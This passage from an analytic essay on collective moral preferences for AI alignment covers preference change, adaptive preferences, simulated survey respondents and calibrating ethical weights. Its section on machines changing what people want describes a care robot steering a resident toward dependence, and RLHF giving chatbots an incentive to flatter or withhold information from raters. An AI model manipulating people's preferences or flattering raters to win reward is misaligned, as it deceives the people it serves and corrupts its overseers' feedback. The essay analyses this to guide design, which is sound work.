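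The samples were small and mostly American, and the participants had nothing at stake. More than a third of the recruits gave too few answers to include. The rest may well have been more conscientious than the public, in which case the figures understate how much people's answers change.

### Tired or wiser

The same group then ran a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions. The cases described each patient by eight features. Participants changed their answers to repeated cases 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case.

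The researchers divided people by how consistent their answers were and by how much their fitted models changed between sessions. Models trained on individuals made errors 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people who were unstable in both ways than for the 147 who were stable in both. In three of four tests, the error rate for the unstable group also rose with the number of questions since training. Random variation around a fixed view would keep the error rate constant, so something in how these people decided was probably changing, even within two weeks.

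The steadier participants also changed, relying on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case a designer should trust their early answers, or they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case the late answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from choices alone and need people's reasons too. The group's interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) fit both explanations, since some people described shortcuts to simplify the decision and some changed their opinions.

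The reasons people give for their answers deserve some suspicion, because people may mistake a choice they didn't make for their own. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that people who rated answers for training AI did not notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the possibility that some preferences did not exist until a researcher asked about them. This seems unlikely in the easy kidney cases, where nearly everyone gave the same answer every time, but it may be true of some people in the hard ones.

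An easier check is to show people their old answers. *PRISM-X* (2026) asked 530 people whether the instructions they had once written for an ideal AI still represented their preferences, and invited them to edit the text. An edit is better evidence of a change of mind than a different choice when a question is repeated. But seeing the old text may persuade people to keep it. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) recommends sampling the same people repeatedly instead, so that passing moods count for less.

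### Forty years of British opinion

Most changes in moral opinion take longer than two weeks. In its British Social Attitudes survey, which began in 1983, the National Centre for Social Research asks people whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are wrong. In 1983, 50% answered "always wrong" and 17% answered "not wrong at all." By 2022, the share answering "not wrong at all" had risen to 67%.

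Suppose a developer in 1983 had written a film guide for families that warned about any conduct that more people called "always wrong" than "not wrong at all". The guide would have put a warning on every film with a same-sex couple. By 2022, at most a third of the public would have answered "always wrong", so the same rule with new data would have removed the warning. The share who answered "not wrong at all" rose by 50 points, about 20 times the margin of error for a sample of 1,700 people (about 2.4 points).

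The change was not steady. By 1987, during the AIDS epidemic, "always wrong" had risen to 64% and "not wrong at all" had fallen to 11%. A developer who updated the guide that year and extended the trend would have expected opinion to become even harsher. The 1987 data were also further from the views of 2022 than the older data. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that models of preferences cannot distinguish moral progress from arbitrary change.

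National figures can change because people change their minds or because older people die and younger ones replace them. In 2012 Dawn Baunach estimated that most of the American shift on same-sex marriage since 1988 came from people changing their minds, and the rest from generational change. The cause makes no difference to a machine's rules, since the living public has a new opinion either way.

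Researchers need to ask the same people at least three times to tell lasting change from wavering. If people have fixed views and answer with some randomness, the first answer predicts the third as well as the second does. If their views change and stay changed, the second answer predicts the third better than the first does. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey applied a test of this kind in 2020 to questions that Americans had answered three times over four years. For most questions, fixed views with random variation fitted the answers better than lasting change did. Lasting changes appeared mainly on prominent public issues, including gay rights.

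### How long a survey lasts

The British figure rose by about 1.3 points a year on average. At that rate, a rule based on the European Values Study could be 12 points out of date by the next wave, nine years later. Surveying every year would not help much with an ordinary sample, because the difference between two samples of 1,067 people has a margin of error of about 4.2 points, more than three years of average change.

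How soon a designer needs new data also depends on how close the average answer is to the point where the decision would change. The care robot's average weight on safety was 0.07 above the first drug's switching point, so with a sampling margin of 0.015 it could fall by about 0.055 before the decision was in doubt. If the average moved toward the switching point by 0.01 a year, the survey result would hold for five and a half years. For the milder drug, where the average was 0.16 from the switching point, it would hold for more than 14 years. A designer could therefore repeat the questions about close decisions often and leave the others alone. An unexpected event such as an epidemic is also a reason to ask again.

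*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a way to reduce the data needed for updates. It keeps a fixed set of six functions, each of which scores an answer on one moral dimension from a psychological questionnaire, and re-estimates only the weights people put on them, so each person requires only six numbers. The researchers tested the method on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, but set the distributions of those people's weights by hand. The test can therefore show that the method follows changes in these six weights, but not that real moral change takes this form. If people start to care about something that none of the six functions measures, new weights will not capture it.

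### Adapting to bad circumstances

A preference can also be stable because someone has given up hope of anything better. Jon Elster examined this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen cites a survey in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In that survey, 48.5% of widowers said their health was ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of widows, who were generally worse off. Sen's explanation is that the widows had learned to expect little and not to complain.

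If a designer surveyed care home residents who had lived for years without privacy, the residents might give privacy little weight because they had become used to living without it. They would give the same answer each time the survey was repeated, so their answers would score very well on a consistency test.

Adaptation isn't always a mistake, though. In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues had dialysis patients and healthy people record their moods for a week on handheld computers. They found no clear difference in mood between the groups, although healthy people expected dialysis to make them much less happy. A public that imagines dialysis as constant misery might therefore give too much weight to years on the waiting list. Patients know better what dialysis is like, but their good moods don't mean they would turn down a transplant.

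Ignoring the residents' answers because they might have adapted to a lack of privacy would be unfair, since it would deny a say to people whose circumstances were already bad. Researchers could instead ask people who have lived both with and without privacy, or offer some residents private rooms and ask everyone again later. If residents give privacy more weight once it is available to them, the low weight they gave it before was probably due to resignation.

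### Earlier and later selves

Even when a person's earlier and later preferences are both real, someone must decide which one the machine should follow. For example, a woman in the early stages of dementia might tell her care robot to report every dose she misses next year, even if she objects by then, and then object when the time comes.

Hare, whose two levels of moral thinking appeared earlier, called her present wish about next year a now-for-then preference, and the wish she will have next year about that same year a then-for-then preference. In *Moral Thinking* he based his account on then-for-then preferences and left now-for-then preferences aside. On this approach the robot should keep quiet. The approach protects people from plans they have outgrown. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined a six-year-old who decides to spend his fiftieth birthday on a roller coaster, and few people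 think the decision binds him at fifty. But ignoring now-for-then preferences also makes advance instructions useless in the cases they are meant for. The woman gave hers because she expected the illness to change what she wanted.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes treating a person's past, present and future selves as a small group and taking a weighted sum of their utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

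Suppose that, by the time of the missed dose, the woman's past self prefers telling the doctor by 1 point, her present self prefers silence by 0.4, and her future self will prefer silence by 0.6. If the past, present and future selves get weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, telling wins by 0.12. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, silence wins by 0.18. Pettigrew allows people to set such weights differently, for instance by giving more to the selves they feel most connected to. But the robot needs the weights when the woman may no longer be able to choose them. Adding the preferences also requires a common scale for her selves, which is the problem of interpersonal comparison within one life. For a national survey, researchers would need everyone's past answers too, which they have only for people in long-running panels.

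Another approach is to follow the preference a person would have if she were well informed, rather than her earlier or later one. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get a kidney. They want a machine to predict what people would judge without ignorance, confusion or bias. Their precedent is the American judge Thurgood Marshall, who argued in the 1970s that people would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. They cite a 1976 study that supported him.

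Correcting people's judgements for ignorance and distortion has the advantage of holding them to their own standards, because hardly anyone defends a judgement by saying that it came from ignorance. If people's choices favored handsome patients, and the same people said that looks shouldn't matter, a designer could remove looks from the model. Deciding which influences count as distortions is harder. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg count intense anger as one, but anger at an injustice may help someone notice it. People also can't learn everything at once, and the order in which they learn things may affect what they conclude. Researchers can't check a prediction about a fully informed person against anybody's actual answer, even if they compute the prediction with simulations.

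### When the machine changes what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical model of how machines can change people's preferences. The model extends the Markov decision process, a standard planning tool that consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probabilities with which actions lead to new situations, and a reward function that scores each step. The extended version adds the person's state of mind, *θ*, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each *θ* has its own reward function, and the machine's actions can change *θ*.

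In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob now wants the system never to show them to him, even if he later becomes a believer. If he did become a believer, he would want the system always to show them, so no policy is best by both his present preferences and those he would have as a believer.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a care robot can encourage a resident to phone her family every evening, keep her talking to the robot, or make no suggestion. After a week of either phoning her family or talking to the robot, she comes to prefer whichever she has been doing.

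| Policy | Weekly rating if she is used to family calls | Weekly rating if she is used to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage family calls | 8 | 3 |
| Keep her talking to the robot | 2 | 9 |
| Make no suggestion | 6 | 6 |

Each of the first two policies is best by the preferences it produces. Suppose she is used to family calls at the start, and the robot tries to maximize the sum of her ratings as she gives them. Over *n* weeks, encouraging family calls earns 8*n*. Robot talk earns 2 in the first week and 9 in each later week, or 9*n* – 7 in total. The two are equal at seven weeks, and after that robot talk wins. A robot that plans for a year will therefore change her preferences, although she would now rate the result at 2. (This assumes that her two possible selves use the same scale.)

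Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose. One is to pick the preferences the designer considers correct. The table applies the other seven to the resident over many weeks.

| What the robot aims for | If she starts out used to family calls | If she starts out used to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Her ratings at each moment | Robot talk | Robot talk |
| The whole period as rated by her final preferences | Robot talk | Robot talk |
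| The whole period as rated by her initial preferences | Family calls | Robot talk |
| Ratings by the preferences she would have had without the robot's influence | Family calls | Robot talk |
| Her ratings at each moment, with no influence on her preferences allowed | Family calls | Robot talk |
| Her rating of the coming week only | Family calls | Robot talk |
| A policy that no possible preference of hers rates below making no suggestion | No suggestion | No suggestion |

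Four of the objectives only preserve whatever she started with, as the last column shows. This seems to protect her in the middle column, but if an earlier robot had already changed her habits, these objectives would keep them changed. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. The last objective avoids both problems by having the robot do nothing, which is a poor result for a robot meant to help.

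Following a person's initial preferences can cause a harmful change. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

The paper compares some of these objectives to existing systems. A recommendation algorithm that maximizes clicks over a long period resembles the first row, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time of the click. RLHF resembles the second, because raters judge a chatbot's answer after reading it. This gives the chatbot an incentive to flatter raters or hide information from them. The paper analyzes these incentives but doesn't measure how much any real system has changed its users' preferences.

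The mathematics also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. If the robot were a music teacher and the resident came to love the piano, the numbers in the table could be the same, but most people would approve. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes asking whether the person still endorses the whole course of events at a chosen later time. This helps with changes people come to regret, but used alone it has the same weakness as the second row, because a resident who is used to the robot would endorse what it did.

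A care company could at least measure the suggestions' influence by switching them off for a random group of residents and comparing their answers with the other residents' a year later. The group without suggestions would show roughly how preferences change on their own. This gets harder once a machine is widely used, because people who don't use a popular chatbot still talk to people who do.

### Preferences as a foundation

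Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, conclude that preferences are the wrong target altogether. They give several reasons:

- People construct preferences from values and reasons, so a record of choices leaves out what the choices were for. It may not even reveal the preferences, because the same behavior can fit very different combinations of goals and mistakes.
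- A utility function puts every option on one scale, but people may have values that they can't compare.
- The theory that rational agents maximize expected utility says nothing about which preferences are acceptable.
- When one person's preferences change or differ between contexts, it is unclear what matching them would mean.
- Adding up many people's preferences is too hard to compute in general, gives people reasons to misreport, and may not track welfare or what people would accept as right.

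One proposal is that machines should follow standards that suit their social roles, agreed on by everyone with a stake in each role. A care robot would follow the standards of a good carer. This handles the resident's evenings better than any row of the table, because a good carer doesn't make a patient dependent on her, even if the patient comes to enjoy it.

The criticism is strong against weights taken from life satisfaction or from travellers' choices of train. It is weaker against public votes on a chatbot's rules and against the kidney studies, which asked who *should* get the kidney. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) restates a point from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues: when people compare two answers for a developer, they mostly judge whether an answer is good of its kind rather than say what they want for themselves. The data may then be usable if it is described as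 judgements of quality instead of preferences. But the paper also notes that such training uses a fixed snapshot, and agreed standards go out of date too, so someone would have to ask the stakeholders again.

*Position* (2026) argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations and not their flaws. It accepts the case against preferences but rejects negotiated standards as the remedy, because people can hold coherent preferences that are legitimate by local standards and still damage their society. If such people negotiate the standards, they may endorse those preferences. The paper proposes a minimum set of objective requirements that no machine may violate, with room for disagreement beyond them.

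A floor of non-negotiable rules would protect people from a hostile majority, as the hard constraints of Greene and colleagues would. But the people who write it may include the prejudices of their time. In 1988, a year after 64% of the British public had called same-sex relations always wrong, Parliament banned local councils from promoting homosexuality. The ban stayed in force in England and Wales until 2003. Legislators writing a floor for machines in 1988 might have included the same ban, and it would have been harder to repeal as a non-negotiable rule.

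## Simulated respondents in place of real ones

Surveys take months, cover few questions and go out of date. If a machine could predict people's answers, researchers could test thousands of rules in an afternoon and repeat the tests every week. They now usually attempt this with *simulated respondents*, language models prompted or trained to answer as a particular person or kind of person would. Proposals to predict preferences are older than these models, and the early ones aimed to predict something harder than survey answers.

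### Two early designs

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent machine serving humanity should predict what everyone would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. The machine would then act where these predicted wishes agreed. To explain *volition*, he imagined a man called Fred who wants a diamond and chooses box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition is box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts.

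Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as on how many people share them. A strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, confused preference of 60%, and preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky also named three reasons for caution about a prediction: "spread" (the person's future wishes are unpredictable), "muddle" (they contradict each other) and "distance" (the person would find them hard to understand today). If there was too much spread and muddle, the machine should call a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing.

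The machine would need a complete readout of each person's brain, or at least an approximate model of each mind, and a way to predict how people would influence one another. Yudkowsky gave no formula for deriving a volition from this data. He thought only a generally intelligent machine could derive one, and that writing an ordinary program to do so would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless." LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* adds the objection that people's values may not converge, and notes that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, keeps the main idea and applies it to the extent that most existing people would predictably want the same things.

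Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, give reasons to prefer such a target to people's present desires. Those desires are inconsistent, and one person's often conflict with another's. A very powerful machine told to satisfy as many desires as possible might find it easiest to rewire everyone to want only to lie on the ground.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a more explicit calculation in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012). His machine first learns a statistical model of the world, including the people in it. It then uses the model of each person to predict how that person would rate a possible future, and combines the ratings:

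value of a future = average over all people of *f*(rating)

The function *f* rises less steeply as ratings get higher, so improving a low rating counts for more than improving a high one. The modelled people judge the future by the values real people hold now, so the machine gains nothing by making people easier to please. The design also requires an accurate model of everyone's values, which nobody has.

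Researchers use simulated respondents to predict what real people would answer today. They can check these predictions by asking those people and counting the mistakes, whereas nobody can check a prediction about a wiser Fred.

### A thousand interviews

The best-known test is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), in which an AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. The interviewer followed a script that sociologists had written for another project, starting with the person's life story, and added its own follow-up questions. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

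To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole interview transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. They compared its answers with the participant's own on 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. Participants also took a personality test, played games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

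In the original analysis, the simulations matched 69% of people's survey answers, and people matched 81% of their own earlier answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the widely quoted result that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the people. Park and colleagues have since repeated the analysis with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, after removing 27 survey questions that resembled questions in the interview.

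| Source of the predicted answers | Matched the person's first answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | about 27% |
| Model given facts such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview improved the model's accuracy by 9 points over predictions from a few facts. An interview much shorter than two hours would provide most of this gain, because the model still matched 67.1% of answers when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript.

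A model could score higher than the last row, because people sometimes change their answers when asked again. If every question had two options and people were equally inconsistent on all of them, a retest figure of 79.5% would mean that a perfect model could reach about 88%.

Interviews didn't help with the games, in which people chose, for example, how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, whatever information the model had been given, about the same as the 0.28 error from predicting the average choice for everyone. The simulated players leaned too far toward the choice that earned the most money, so a designer who relied on them might underestimate how much people will give up to be fair.

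In the experiments, the simulations were good at telling large effects from small ones but exaggerated the size of the effects. The typical effect was 4.9 times too large with the richest data and 8.2 times too large with demographic facts alone. One experiment tested how much people's blame for a harm depends on whether it seemed intentional. A designer could learn from a simulation that intent matters, but should not use it to set how much weight intent gets in an ethical rule.

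The participants all spoke English, and Democrats were overrepresented. Three of the researchers later founded a company that sells simulations of human behavior, though they collected the data and did the first analysis before that.

### Checks against new polls

Predicting individual answers is a different task from measuring a collective preference. A simulation that gets a quarter of the individual answers wrong can still get the national percentage right if its errors cancel out, while one with fewer errors can get the percentage badly wrong if they are all in the same direction.

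The American polling organization Pew Research Center tested how closely simulated respondents reproduce national percentages. It built a "digital twin" for each person who had answered one of three recent surveys of randomly selected Americans. The model, Claude Opus 4.6, received a profile of the person and answered the same questionnaire (*Methodology*, 2026). The simulated percentages differed from the real ones by an average of 12 points across nearly 300 questions, and on about 28% of the questions the average difference was more than 15 points (*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, 2026).

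An error of that size could easily reverse a close decision, such as whether the care robot tells the doctor about a missed dose.

Simulated respondents match real ones more closely on familiar questions. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, simulations came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The three work with a survey firm, which has a commercial reason to find fault with simulations, but Pew's results show a similar pattern. Few polls exist on rules for care robots, so simulations may be less accurate there.

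*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports more encouraging figures for a model small enough to run on a laptop. Error here is the share of answers that would have to change for the simulated percentages to match the real ones. On questions kept out of training, but from surveys the model had seen, its error was 4.5%, slightly below the 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics and the 5.6% for simply using the national figure. On entirely new questions, Claude Opus 5.5 had an error of 3.3% after seeing a few examples, compared with 4.7% for the specialized model. The questions and methods differ too much from Pew's for these figures to show that simulation has improved since.

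### Too much agreement

Simulated respondents give less varied answers than real ones do. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) gives the example of a question about whether the United States or China benefits more from their trade. Among simulated Americans, 98% answered China, compared with 42% of real Americans. Another 24% of real Americans said both countries benefit equally, and 19% were unsure.

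The simulated respondents also avoided the ends of many scales. When Pew asked how well the phrase "keeps his promises" describes Trump, 56% of real people chose an extreme answer ("very well" or "not at all well"), compared with 8% of simulated ones. Such a simulation loses information about how strongly people feel, which a designer needs to tell a majority with a mild preference from a minority with a strong one. A rule that lets a minority veto what it strongly opposes would receive few strong objections.

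Park and colleagues measured the same problem by dividing the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real ones. The ratio was 0.70 when the simulation used only demographic facts and 0.87 when it also used interviews and survey answers. The simulated people were also too consistent in their politics. The average correlation between an attitude and the person's ideology was 0.26 among the real participants, 0.38 in the simulation with interviews and survey answers, and 0.57 in the one with only demographic facts.

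Simulated people within a group look too similar, and *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the groups look too different from each other. In January 2026, 72% of real Republicans and 6% of real Democrats approved of Trump, counting those who lean toward each party. The simulated figures were 88% and 7%, which widened the gap from 66 points to 81. A designer who looked for separate agreements between groups, as researchers did with European countries, might find divisions that came partly from the simulation.

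### Minorities, wording and news

Pew Research Center also compared errors within groups, which averaged 12.5 points for White adults, 13.5 for Asian adults, 13.9 for Hispanic adults and 15.1 for Black adults. Small groups also have more random error in the real survey, but with a few hundred people this would add only a few tenths of a point to errors so large. The error for Republicans was 16.1 points, so even a group that makes up nearly half the country can be simulated inaccurately.

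Better data can reduce this unfairness. In the interview study, accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups when the model had only demographic facts. With interviews and survey answers, the gap fell to 5.2 points. Those groups also differed by 5.2 points in how consistently they repeated their own answers. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points, so a designer can't assume that every group benefits.

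The wording of the prompt can also change the results. In 2024 James Bisbee and colleagues reported that small changes in wording shifted the answers of people simulated with ChatGPT, and that the same prompt gave different results three months later. The problem may be smaller with newer models and richer data, because Park and colleagues tried several versions of their prompt on 64 participants and found no difference in accuracy. The choice of model still matters. In Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on different questions. GPT-5.1 was apparently within 5 points on whether immigration officers may cover their faces, while Claude was off by 21.

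A language model learns from text written before a certain date, so it can miss opinions that people form later. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that real approval of Trump fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, while the simulated figure was 46% both times, close to the real figure from early 2025. Only 3% of simulated respondents had heard a lot about data centers, compared with 25% of real people. Similarly, a model trained on older surveys and used to simulate the British public in 1987 would probably have missed the effect of the AIDS epidemic on attitudes to homosexuality.

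### Unfamiliar games

A designer often wants to know how people would react to a rule that doesn't exist yet. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with three kinds of game whose rules can vary. In one, players choose how much of their money to put into a shared account that benefits the group. In another, three players trade chips that are worth different amounts to each of them. In the last, players ask for a sum of money and get a bonus if their request relates in a certain way to another player's.

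The researchers used a language model to score earlier players on features such as how sharply they cut their contributions after others behaved badly. They then gave these profiles to a second model, which simulated the game, and kept the features that brought its results closest to those of real players. They tested the profiles on new people playing under new rules. A simulation scores 0 if it does no better than an uninformed guess, and 100 if it is as close to the real results as another human sample would be.

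| Game | No profile | Best general persona | Best single feature | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared account | –1.0 | 18.6 | 65.5 | 62.5 |
| Trading chips | 40.5 | 50.8 | 77.5 | 53.1 |
| Requesting money | 12.2 | 37.1 | 73.5 | 70.8 |

The general personas were ready-made descriptions of people, some based on census-style facts and some on long surveys. One relevant fact about behavior worked better than any of them, and adding every other feature did not clearly improve the results. But the fact has to come from the right kind of game. When the researchers simulated the shared account using the best feature from the money-request game, the score was –68.0, far worse than with no profile.

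They also tried to improve the general personas by reweighting them, which means counting some personas more than others so that the simulated results match earlier human data. This did not close the gap in any of the three games. One likely reason is that reweighting cannot add behavior that no persona shows. In Pew's poll, for instance, 9% of real people answered that "a good role model" describes Trump very well, but no simulated respondent did, so no reweighting could have reproduced that 9%.

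In the money-request game, the best profiles matched the overall mix of requests across many payoff rules, but the simulation with no profile did better when Na and colleagues looked at each rule separately. A designer choosing between two particular rules needs accurate predictions for each one.

### Correcting a simulation with real answers

Researchers can ask some real people the same question they asked the simulated ones, measure the simulation's error, and subtract it from the simulated result. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published a general version of this method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. Broska, Howes and van Loon proposed a similar way to combine real and simulated people in *The Mixed Subjects Design* (2025).

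Suppose researchers simulate 100,000 people, and 70% of them approve of letting a care robot report missed doses. The researchers also ask 500 randomly chosen real people, and 60% approve. Among the simulated versions of those 500 people, 68% approve, so the simulation overstates approval by 8 points.

corrected estimate = 70% – (68% – 60%) = 62%

The real sample alone would have given 60%. The simulation indicates that these 500 people were probably a little less approving than the population.

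With so many simulated people, nearly all the remaining error comes from the 500 real ones:

margin = 1.96 × √((*m* – *b*²) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of real people, *b* is the average error (0.08) and *m* is the share of people whose simulated answer is wrong. If 24% of the simulated answers are wrong, adding 100,000 simulated people to the 500 real ones barely reduces the margin, from 4.3 points to 4.2. If only 10% are wrong, the margin falls to 2.7 points, which would take about 1,280 real people without simulation.

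A refinement is to let the simulation adjust the human result only as far as its answers track real ones. In the 24% case, using about half of the adjustment works best. It gives an estimate of 61% with a margin of 3.7 points, about the margin that 660 real people would give. The saving is useful but modest, and wavering limits further improvement.

The correction works only for the question and the population the researchers asked about. In Pew's comparison, the simulation overstated approval of Trump by 12 points and understated acceptance of face coverings by 21, so subtracting the first error from the second result would have made that result less accurate. Corrections also go out of date. In January the simulation overstated Trump's approval by 9 points. Subtracting 9 from its April estimate of 46% gives 37%, but real approval had fallen to 34%.

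A simulation can also be right about the national figure and wrong about a minority. If it overstates approval by 6 points among 90% of the population and by 26 points among the other 10%, the average error is 8 points. Subtracting 8 points from both groups' figures corrects the national figure but leaves the minority's approval 18 points too high. To fix that, researchers need enough real answers from the minority, and a random sample of 500 people would include only about 50 of its members.

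### What simulation saves

Simulated respondents save the most work before a survey begins. Comparing every pair of 100 possible rules would take about 5.3 million answers, as calculated earlier. If a simulation could pick out the 200 pairs most worth asking about, the survey would need only about 213,000 answers. Researchers could also use the simulation to find confusing questions or to look for cases where two rules lead to different actions.

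Researchers may discard a disputed question because it looks settled in the simulation, as trade with China did at 98%. They could guard against this by also asking real people about a random sample of the discarded pairs. If the simulation was wrong about many of them, researchers would have to ask people about the rest too.

Good simulations also cost money. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60, or about $63,000 in all, which makes sense if researchers reuse the interviews for many questions. Pew simulated only 6,700 of the 8,512 people in one survey because running the model was expensive. Simulations also require new surveys, since old answers can't show how far opinion has moved.

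Simulation seems most attractive for people whom surveys miss, such as the care home residents left out of the British well-being figures. A model could produce answers for them immediately, but nobody could tell how wrong those answers were without real ones from residents. One of the main reasons for using collective preferences is that people are entitled to a say in rules that affect them, and even accurate predictions would not give them that say. A resident whose robot followed a simulated vote would have had no chance to object to the question, change her mind after hearing from others, or refuse to take part. Deane (2026) states in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that Pew doesn't use AI to create or model public opinion.

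## Setting ethical weights by running simulated societies

Besides using simulation to predict survey answers, researchers can use it to test thousands of ethical weights for machines and keep the ones that produce the best results.

A proposal for an "ethics calculator" shows why a designer might want to set ethical weights by running simulated societies. The calculator would help a very capable machine choose between options by listing what each one destroys and builds. Arson, for instance, destroys property and violates someone's rights, and may also cause pain or death. Each item has a weight, and the machine picks the option with the highest expected total. The proposal's author chose the weights by feel, and set the weight on rights high so that a machine wouldn't violate them on a large scale for the greater good. The plan for valuing a human life includes earning potential and attractiveness,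 at weights still to be decided, though many people would give both a weight of zero. The author thinks only limited ranges of weights avoid absurd results, but this test also relies on one person's sense of what is absurd.

### Try, score and adjust

To find weights by simulation, a designer picks a set of weights, runs the model, scores the result, and repeats with adjusted weights until the score stops improving. This is a form of *calibration*, adjusting a model's numbers until its output matches a chosen target. The model is often an *agent-based simulation*, a computer model of many decision-makers that shows what their rules produce when they interact.

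A simulation's results can surprise the people who wrote its rules. Lasquety-Reyes (2023), in *Computer Simulations of Ethics*, describes Thomas Schelling's model of housing from the 1970s. The simulated residents wanted only to avoid being an extreme minority in their neighborhood, but their moves divided the city into segregated areas that none of them had wanted.

Suppose a designer simulates a care home where patients sometimes skip doses, and runs it for a year at each of three weights on safety. (The numbers are invented.)

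| Weight on safety | Relapses | Reports to the doctor against a patient's wish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 150 |

To choose a row, the designer needs to decide how many unwanted reports are as bad as one relapse. Moving from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 50 unwanted reports and prevents 8 relapses, which is worthwhile if a relapse is more than 6.25 times as bad as an unwanted report. Moving from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 90 unwanted reports and prevents only 3 relapses, so a relapse would have to be more than 30 times as bad.

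The exchange rate is itself an ethical weight, and the simulation does not determine it. The simulation converts a weight on outcomes, which people can picture, into a weight on the robot's decisions, which they would struggle to set. It also reduces the precision a survey needs, because researchers only have to find out whether the public's exchange rate is below 6.25, above 30, or in between.

If the programmer chooses the exchange rate instead, the simulation may only return the programmer's opinion. Lasquety-Reyes describes a 2010 project by Steven Mascaro and others, who simulated generations of creatures that ate, reproduced and sometimes harmed each other. They ran the simulation with and without a given act, and called the act good if it raised the population's total health. They found rape to be wrong under all conditions, but they had decided that a rape took 70 units of health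 from the victim and gave the rapist 5, and these numbers largely determined the answer. Lasquety-Reyes asks why the loss should be 70 and not 100 or 150. The exact figure hardly matters for rape, but it could decide the result for an act with large benefits and large harms.

### The smallest sufficient weight

Some researchers avoid setting an exchange rate between ethics and other goals by requiring that ethics always come first. They then need only an ethical weight large enough to guarantee that priority. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, show how to calculate such a weight for a machine that learns by trial and error to maximize its reward.

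In their example, a simulated commuter finds garbage blocking the path to work. Throwing it aside is quick but may hit another pedestrian, while carrying it to a bin takes longer. The commuter gets one reward for reaching work and another for civil behavior, and the designer adds them:

total reward = own reward + *w* × ethical reward

If a harmful path earns 10 and a decent one earns 7 + *w*, then *w* must exceed 3. A path that is only partly decent can require more. Suppose it earns 9 + 0.5*w*. The decent path beats it only if 7 + *w* is greater than 9 + 0.5*w*, so *w* must exceed 4. In general, *w* must be greater than the following ratio for every less ethical path:

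own reward given up by taking the decent path / ethical reward gained by taking it

The algorithm computes the best behavior for every possible *w* and finds the value above which the most ethical behavior is always the best. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) restates the theorem that a large enough weight exists whenever fully ethical behavior is possible.

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, tested the method on a simulated robot that delivers a package across a narrow bridge. The robot may accidentally push someone off the bridge, and people may fall into the water and need rescuing. The required weight was 0.53 if the robot always began in the same state, but rose to 3.56 when Dargasz considered every state the robot could be in. The state that required the highest weight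 was one where the robot was about to deliver the package and had to turn back to save someone.

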